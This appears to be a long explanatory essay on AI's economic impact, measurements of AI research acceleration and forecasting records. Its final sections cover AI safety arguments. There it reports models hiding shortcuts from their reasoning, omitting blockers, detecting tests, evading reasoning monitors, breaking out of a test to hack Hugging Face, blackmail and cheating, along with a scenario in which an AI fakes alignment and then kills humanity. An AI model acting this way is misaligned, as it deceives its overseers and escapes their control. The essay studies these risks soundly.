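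The two sides disagree mainly about how general AI will be. A combine harvester replaced the people who threshed grain but couldn't do a travel agent's job, so each job had to wait for its own invention. That is why there was a long tail of tasks that machines took over slowly. An AI that could learn any job the way a person does wouldn't need a separate invention for each, so there would be no long tail. A century of data on harvesters and typewriters would then be of little use for predicting its effects.

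At present, people are clearly a weak link. In Merali's experiment, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they improved the weaker models' work but made the best models' work worse. A company could avoid this by having AI do tasks like these alone, but that would be harder where AI needs to act as well as write. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, people with AI were not clearly faster than people without it. But they had only basic chatbots, and an agent might do much better.

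### Energy, regulation and demand

Even an AI that could do every job would need power and raw materials. A decade of 30% annual growth would make the economy nearly 14 times as big, and the world can't currently build power stations that quickly. Robots may eventually build them, as believers in explosive growth expect, but people have to build the first robots and power stations, and new mines take time to start producing. Energy therefore seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, though growth would eventually reach the physical limits that Karnofsky described.

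Governments could also prevent explosive growth by banning AI from many jobs or by taking years to issue every permit. Erdil and Besiroglu regard the strength of regulation as one of the main open questions. But regulation would have to stay in force nearly everywhere. If a country with 1% of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce as much as the rest of the world combined within 20 years. Other governments would be under enormous pressure to copy it or stop it.

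The weaker objection about demand is that people without jobs couldn't buy anything, so there would be no reason to produce more. But the income would go to whoever owned the machines, and they could spend it on more machines. Output could still grow, though that might be a terrible society to live in. The stronger objection is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Many parents would refuse a robot nanny however good it was, and people still watch human chess players even though computers play better. If such work is essential to what people want, it can never pass to AI, and h never reaches zero.

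In that case, Baumol's effect would make growth statistics a poor guide to how much life had changed. If AI made legal advice and medical diagnosis almost free, their share of spending would collapse. People might then spend most of their money on live music and childcare, whose output would hardly grow, so measured growth could be quite ordinary despite radical change.

### The figures for 2026

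American workers produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the Second World War. In that quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The official release does not explain the increase. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) says productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, and suggests that weak hiring may now be holding it back.

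The jobs figures don't look like mass replacement either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the United States had 6,000 fewer jobs in November than in October, practically no change, and unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year before. But unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number in work hardly changed. With employment flat and productivity up by 2.1%, output must have grown by roughly 2%.

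A labour force can shrink because AI has driven people out of work and they have given up looking, or because the country is ageing and has little immigration. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment, and that companies can't hire because hardly anyone is available.

The clearest effect of AI in these reports so far comes from investment in it, which Rainey credits with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Building a data centre counts towards output straight away, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. A construction boom could therefore be mistaken for a productivity boom. If AI investment collapsed, the fall in output could also hide real productivity gains.

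These figures show that explosive growth hasn't started, since growth of 30% a year would be obvious, but they can't show whether Acemoglu is right. If productivity growth in any one year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, it would take about 18 years of data to be fairly sure that AI was adding 0.7 points a year, and about 1,800 years to be fairly sure that it was adding 0.07. Experiments and surveys of working time will settle that question long before the national statistics do.

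The models of explosive growth are even harder to test, because they predict very little until AI can do nearly everything. Growth of 2% in 2026 fits Davidson's argument as well as it fits Jones and Tonetti's, so people who believe in explosive growth can't count it in their favour. The models also deserve some suspicion because their predictions don't differ from their rivals' until the last moment.

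### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners asked 69 economists what AI would do to the American economy. The typical economist expected growth of about 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are closer to 2%, but growth at that rate would not be unusual.

Their forecast didn't assume that AI would stall. On average, they gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days and run laboratories with some human help. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does the work of a highly competent chief executive, outperforms every software engineer and controls robots that do nearly all factory work faster than people.

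The researchers also asked what would happen if the rapid scenario came true. The typical economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, which would make the economy 25% larger by then than in their ordinary forecast. They expected bigger changes in employment and wealth. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, about half of it because of AI, and the richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth.

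Their reasons were mostly the ones above. New technology takes decades to raise productivity, human labour holds back some industries, and chips and power stations take years to build. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. This last reason is the least convincing, because in 1750 nobody had seen an economy grow by 2% a year for a century, and a few generations later it was normal.

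It is hard to see how the economists got from those robots to 3.5% growth. If machines can do nearly all factory work and run companies, few weak links are left, and a country can build more machines whenever it wants more labour. Perhaps the economists expected nurses, judges and building permits to limit growth, which would be a good reason. Perhaps they didn't take the scenario seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute found them very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the rate Davidson's argument would lead them to expect.

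## Measurements of AI progress and the record of forecasts

Economic statistics may take decades to show who is right about growth, but researchers can measure AI directly. These measurements are most relevant to the essays' claim that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the best-known measurement, the "50% time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time.

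METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and records how long they take over its tasks. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's time horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

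OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. This is different from how long it could work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Its success rate also varied between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complicated program, where every repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

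Time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Williams takes the newer figure from METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every three to four months multiplies it by 8 to 16. An AI with a one-hour horizon would take about six and a half years to reach a working year of 2,000 hours at the old rate, and a little over three years if its horizon doubled every three and a half months.

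The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, though for some tasks it only has an estimate. ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for errors in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

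The older tasks are also mostly too short to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Reliability and messy work

Most jobs require success more than half the time. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Extending the curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives a horizon of about half a minute at 99% reliability.

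METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects that horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. If it does, and horizons double every four months, models would need nearly three years after GPT-5 to do at 99% reliability what GPT-5 did at 50%. So the capability–reliability gap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is compatible with very fast progress, but it means dependable AI arrives years after the first impressive demonstration.

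METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. The people METR hires know as little about the project as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone who has worked on it for years. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged all of their work instead of running automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but some fields were far behind others.

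Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three of them, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

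### The feedback condition

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and the first improvement takes 12 months. Each improvement makes the AI 1.5 times as fast at research. If each improvement also takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. But if each takes 1.8 times as much work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, even though the AI gets faster at research every time.

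| Work needed, compared with the last improvement | Second improvement | Tenth improvement | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 9.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.8 times | 14.4 months | 62 months | 26 years |

In the top row, the total time never exceeds five years, no matter how many improvements are made, and the improvements continue until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. In the bottom row there is no explosion, even though AI does all the research from the start.

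Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. If people still do part of the research, or the AI has to wait for experiments to finish, each improvement speeds up research by less than 1.5 times, which moves the company towards the bottom row. Buying more chips moves it back up, but the company can't buy them faster than factories make them.

A single speed-up is weak evidence for recursive self-improvement, because AI could make a company's research twice as fast and then have no further effect on its pace. A speed-up that kept growing without a matching rise in staff or computing power would be much stronger evidence.

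### METR at Anthropic

The best available evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, though it let METR use its models for free.

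METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

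When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

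Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

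Mowshowitz thought that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's main estimate compares one year with the period before it, so a lasting jump to a faster, steady pace could produce the same average as a pace that is still rising. Only a rising pace would suggest a loop like the one in the table's top row. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, made without the latest internal models, was about 1.7 times. Given the uncertainty, the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is far too small to show that the speed-up is growing.

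METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

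### Delegated work at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. Most of the agents' work was still well below the level of choosing what to research, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

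In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish tasks without human help. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed widely by kind of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

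The writer Ramez Naam thinks the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared real work at OpenAI and Google with time horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the projected horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his estimate for OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI's agents had a horizon of only about 12 minutes.

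METR's curve gives a rough check on this. If the two groups of tasks are typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, OpenAI's October figures fit a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In March the two horizons would have been about 51 minutes and 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely grew.

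A curve drawn through two points can't be precise, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range OpenAI reported. But if the pattern is real, both sides are partly right, because agents are quickly getting better at long tasks but people still can't rely on them even for short ones.

Real tasks are also harder to score than benchmark tasks. Some requests are impossible or badly worded, and a skilled person wouldn't reach an 80% success rate on those either. Researchers probably also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam discusses the problem of impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

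Narayanan raises a different objection, that delegating more tasks to AI isn't the same as making faster progress. A researcher who used to run one experiment a day may now have agents run ten. If the other nine weren't worth running, they add expense without advancing the research. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as its measures of activity, and that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

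The amount of code researchers write has the same weakness. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that if Anthropic's staff write eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, each researcher could be getting nearly three times as much done. The calculation treats research as an equal blend of code and everything else, so output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. It also assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader replied that AI let their team test more product ideas but that they found good ones about as often as before. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also found eight times as much code, but only 30% more finished software.

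The best reply to Narayanan is that METR looked at results as well as activity. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast, something has made its research more productive, and wasted experiments or unnecessary code wouldn't do that. But the results METR could measure were mostly scores on tasks with clear answers. For the loop to continue, the new models also have to be better at research, including the parts without clear answers.

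### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part of taste with eight open-ended problems typical of AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, using up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

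Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. The experts used the same AI coder but couldn't use AI to design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing each model needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

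The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is impressive, because many people expected taste to be one of the last parts of research that AI could take over. It also matters for the feedback condition, because if chips limit how many experiments a company can run, a researcher who needs half as much computing for each experiment can run as many as one with twice the chips.

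The newest models reach a good result much sooner, but the models' final scores have not begun to improve any faster. Relative to the experts' scores, these scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made them quick to check, whereas researchers in a real laboratory have to decide which problems are worth months of work and may not find out for a long time whether they chose well.

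METR's November update included tasks closer to that kind of judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

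OpenAI's September report is similarly mixed. Agents had become so good at fixing problems with the company's research systems that fewer researchers attended other teams' help sessions, and one team had stopped holding them. But a person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

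None of this rules out recursive self-improvement. Research might still go several times faster if people kept choosing the problems and AI did everything else. But choosing problems would then be the bottleneck, so how much faster research could get would depend on how quickly AI learned to do that too.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The measurements don't settle how fast AI will improve, so it helps to know who has predicted its progress well. Williams cites a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI reached it in July 2025.

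A single surprise doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but it still counts against the forecast. Someone who had given the medal a 23% chance would deserve ten times as much credit, even though they would also have thought it unlikely. Despite their general skill, the superforecasters evidently made a large error about AI.

By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. That judgment reflects some selection bias, because people remember scenarios that came true and forget the rest. A scenario is also harder to score than a probability, because it contains many claims of different scope. Still, Kokotajlo wrote his before ChatGPT existed, when few people were willing to describe the next five years in detail.

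Kokotajlo's next scenario, "AI 2027", has a more mixed record. Published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, it describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Some of its early predictions were ahead of actual progress. In the discussion that tdo started, one reader pointed out that "AI 2027" predicted the best AI would score 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the actual figure was about 75%. Another noted that its chart showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's.

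In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April forecast had, because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By October 2026, the version that Jaffe and Sherburn used had a median date for superintelligence of mid-2030. Only part of the gap between 2027 and 2030 reflects a change of mind. The 2027 date came from a scenario, which describes one plausible course of events, while the 2030 date is a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

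The latest evidence favors earlier dates. Mowshowitz calculated that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". If METR is right, its forecasters' reason for moving their dates back looks weaker. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive, and it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that their eight problems are representative of real research.

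Other well-informed forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that there had been a reasonable case that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's was little more than two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical trend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

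In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecast already looked much too conservative.

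These forecasters' predictions for the next year or two were mostly off by months or by a factor of two or three. The superforecasters, by contrast, thought something that was three years away was very unlikely to happen so soon. This record favours people who follow AI closely over people who rely on general caution. It is weaker support for confident dates for superintelligence, because nobody has a record of predicting anything like it. A trend in software tasks could continue for years without showing when an AI will choose good research problems.

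### Speed and direction

Williams counts himself among the sceptics, but the record has made him careful about what he doubts. Under what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", a sceptic doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human thought depends on something mysterious that no machine could copy. He gives Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker as examples of people who hold this kind of view.

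The superintelligence perspective holds that AI will soon do more of the work of building AI, that it will surpass people at more things and by a huge margin, and that it will change the world within years. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments count only against how soon or how large these changes will be. Bottlenecks, unreliable agents and slow institutions are good reasons to expect a longer wait, but they don't show that AI will stop short of transforming the world.

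The measurements fit that description quite well. AI did more research at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 than in 2025, and even Naam's figures show agents improving. The disagreement is about whether a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks leads to an automated laboratory in 2028 or in 2048.

A sceptic could fairly answer that agreeing about direction is too easy. In 1960 most computer scientists would have agreed that computers would eventually do far more, and many expected human-level AI within a generation. They were right about the direction, but a government that had reorganised its economy around their dates would have made an expensive mistake.

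Williams argues more convincingly that sceptics must accept they might be wrong about the speed of AI progress, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Someone who gives "AI 2027" only a one in ten chance of being roughly right still has good reason to want governments to prepare for it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

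## The safety researchers' argument and Pinker's dispute with Scott Alexander

Even if AI takes over AI research in the next few years, the result will be good only if people can control what it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think people can't. In their 2025 book, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, literally everyone will die.

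Their argument has four premises:

1. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and they can't read its goals off those numbers.
2. Training doesn't fix a system's goals. It rewards good behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training.
3. A system far more capable than people would pursue its goals against ours. People use land and energy that it could use, and they might try to switch it off.
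4. There may be no second try. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could correct a superintelligence that had already taken control.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and it produced people who like sex and sugar. For most of history, those tastes helped people have surviving children. Then people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let them enjoy sex without having children and sweetness without the calories. An AI's goals might match what it was trained for just as loosely, and nobody would notice until the AI had better ways to pursue them.

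The comparison is useful but a little unfair to AI developers, who can inspect their systems and retrain them. People who bred wolves for friendliness got dogs, which mostly like people. But dogs are less intelligent than their breeders, so they don't show whether the same approach would work on an AI more intelligent than its developers.

The claim that a very capable system would work against people relies on two older ideas. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine could understand human morality perfectly and not act on it. In a blog post that shares the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this thesis one of the "crucial underpinnings" of the case for doom. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps help with nearly every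 goal. For example, a machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells shoes would both do better with more computers and no off switch.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

"AI 2027" turns this argument into a story in which a company uses each AI to help build the next one. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against its developers. Agent-4 is also misaligned and does work against them. The story's authors have since moved their predicted dates later.

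The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops in time and builds an AI that its staff can understand. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". In the part of this ending that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, people first get cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and share prices 20 times today's. Then, in mid-2030, the AI decides that humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

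Until its last few months, the "race" ending reads like one of the optimists' essays. A government in the story that judged AI by its results would have been delighted up to that point. So if AI does start curing diseases, that will be wonderful for patients, but it won't show that people are in control of AI.

A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to be true. Alexander, who helped write it, could be wrong about the year and the weapon and still be right about who wins. But readers should judge the argument by its premises, not by how vividly someone has imagined the end.

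### What the 2026 tests found

Almost nobody disputes that companies train AI systems instead of designing them in detail. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the process as closer to "growing" something than "building" it. The claim that training leaves a system's goals uncertain is more controversial, but researchers can partly test it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

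This is what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The penalty measured the writing, so training improved the writing and made the shortcuts harder to see. But this isn't evidence of a hidden plan, because a model can learn to leave out a sentence that lowers its score without having any goal beyond the task.

Google's other results were more comforting. Google built tests to get Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, and it didn't. In rare cases during training, though, the model did try to game its grading.

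OpenAI's results were mixed too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If the worst a system does is fail to mention a missing file, and extra instructions mostly fix that, then alignment looks like an ordinary engineering problem.

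The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, is less reassuring. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These findings affect how much anyone can trust the good results. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises four tests in five, the testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 19 in 20, they will measure 0.25% and may think the model has improved, though its behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed.

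In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. To safety researchers, this looks like a system pursuing its task past the limits its owners wanted. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) blames OpenAI. He compares its conduct to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge.

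Both readings can be right. Carelessness explains why nothing stopped the models, but it doesn't make them any better at respecting limits. Nor is it reassuring, because people can stay in control of dangerous machines only if the companies that build them are careful. Still, the models were doing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down, so the attack is much better evidence that AI can get out of a test than that it will try to rule anyone.

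### Amodei's objection

Amodei, whose essay appeared on 26 January 2026, finds both extremes in this debate unconvincing. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that appears in about 2027 and can take ten steps for every one that other countries take. He thought such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The geniuses would have no bodies, but they could take over existing robots and design new ones. They could also act through people, since people already carry out orders from bosses they have never met.

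The question is then whether the geniuses would choose to. Some people say they couldn't, because a machine does only what people train it to do. This is close to Andreessen's view that "AI doesn't want". Amodei answered with a list of unintended things AI systems have already done, including deception, blackmail and cheating on tests by hacking the software. He thought a robot vacuum cleaner was a poor comparison for such systems.

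But Amodei also rejected the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. As he described the argument, companies train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns this general lesson and applies it to the real world, which it treats as another task. He objected that this argument is too vague to count as proof. In particular, he thought it relied on a hidden assumption that an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

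According to Amodei, real models aren't like that. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, picking up many humanlike motivations and personalities. Later training seems mostly to select among these instead of giving the model a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a straw man. He quoted Yudkowsky on the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky said he gave it a single goal only to make the example easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would behave the same way because it would seek resources for all hundred.

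A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong, where it is titled *On the Adolescence of Technology*, thought the charge of straw-manning was unfair. The reader argued that an AI with many goals would end up acting as though it had only one, so Amodei had described the safety researchers' view correctly. In the reader's view, Amodei's mistake was to call it a hidden assumption when the researchers had argued for it at length.

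A small example shows how many goals can turn into one. Suppose an AI divides its resources between two things so as to get the highest total of:

value = √x + ln(1 + y)

Here x is what the AI spends on paperclips and y is what it spends on something else, whose value levels off sooner. With 100 units of resources, the best split is about 83 for paperclips and 17 for the other thing. With a million units, it is about 998,000 and 2,000, so the share spent on the other thing falls from about 17% to 0.2%.

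Yudkowsky is therefore right that adding goals doesn't make an AI harmless. But measured in total resources, rather than as a share, the second goal gets more than a hundred times as much from the richer AI as from the poorer one. If that goal is people's welfare, an AI that gives it only a little weight might leave us a very comfortable planet and use the rest of the galaxy to make paperclips.

So the number of goals matters much less than whether one of them concerns people. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training would probably miss this goal or produce a distorted version of it, such as wanting people to be sedated and smiling. That is possible, but models learn from books and conversations in which people matter to nearly everyone, so some concern for people seems much more likely than it would be if their goals were chosen at random.

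Mowshowitz also expects the complicated personality to disappear. He thinks it is a way of coping with limited ability, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act in whatever way best serves its goals, as people do when they master a narrow skill. The comparison gives his argument little support, because a chess grandmaster plays closer to perfectly than a beginner but is as complicated as anyone else away from the board.

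He is more convincing about rules. An AI that follows principles, or tries to have a good character, could still decide that it would do more good with more power, as many well-meaning politicians have. Developers could block that conclusion by training it never to resist correction. But they would need to know whether that rule would hold after years of training that rewards results, and the Google accident gives some reason to doubt it.

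Amodei settled on a milder version of the danger. He argues that AI systems behave strangely for many reasons, and that as they get better at long tasks, some of this behaviour will become persistent and focused. Some of that will be destructive. An AI might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. He doesn't consider any of this certain or even likely, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

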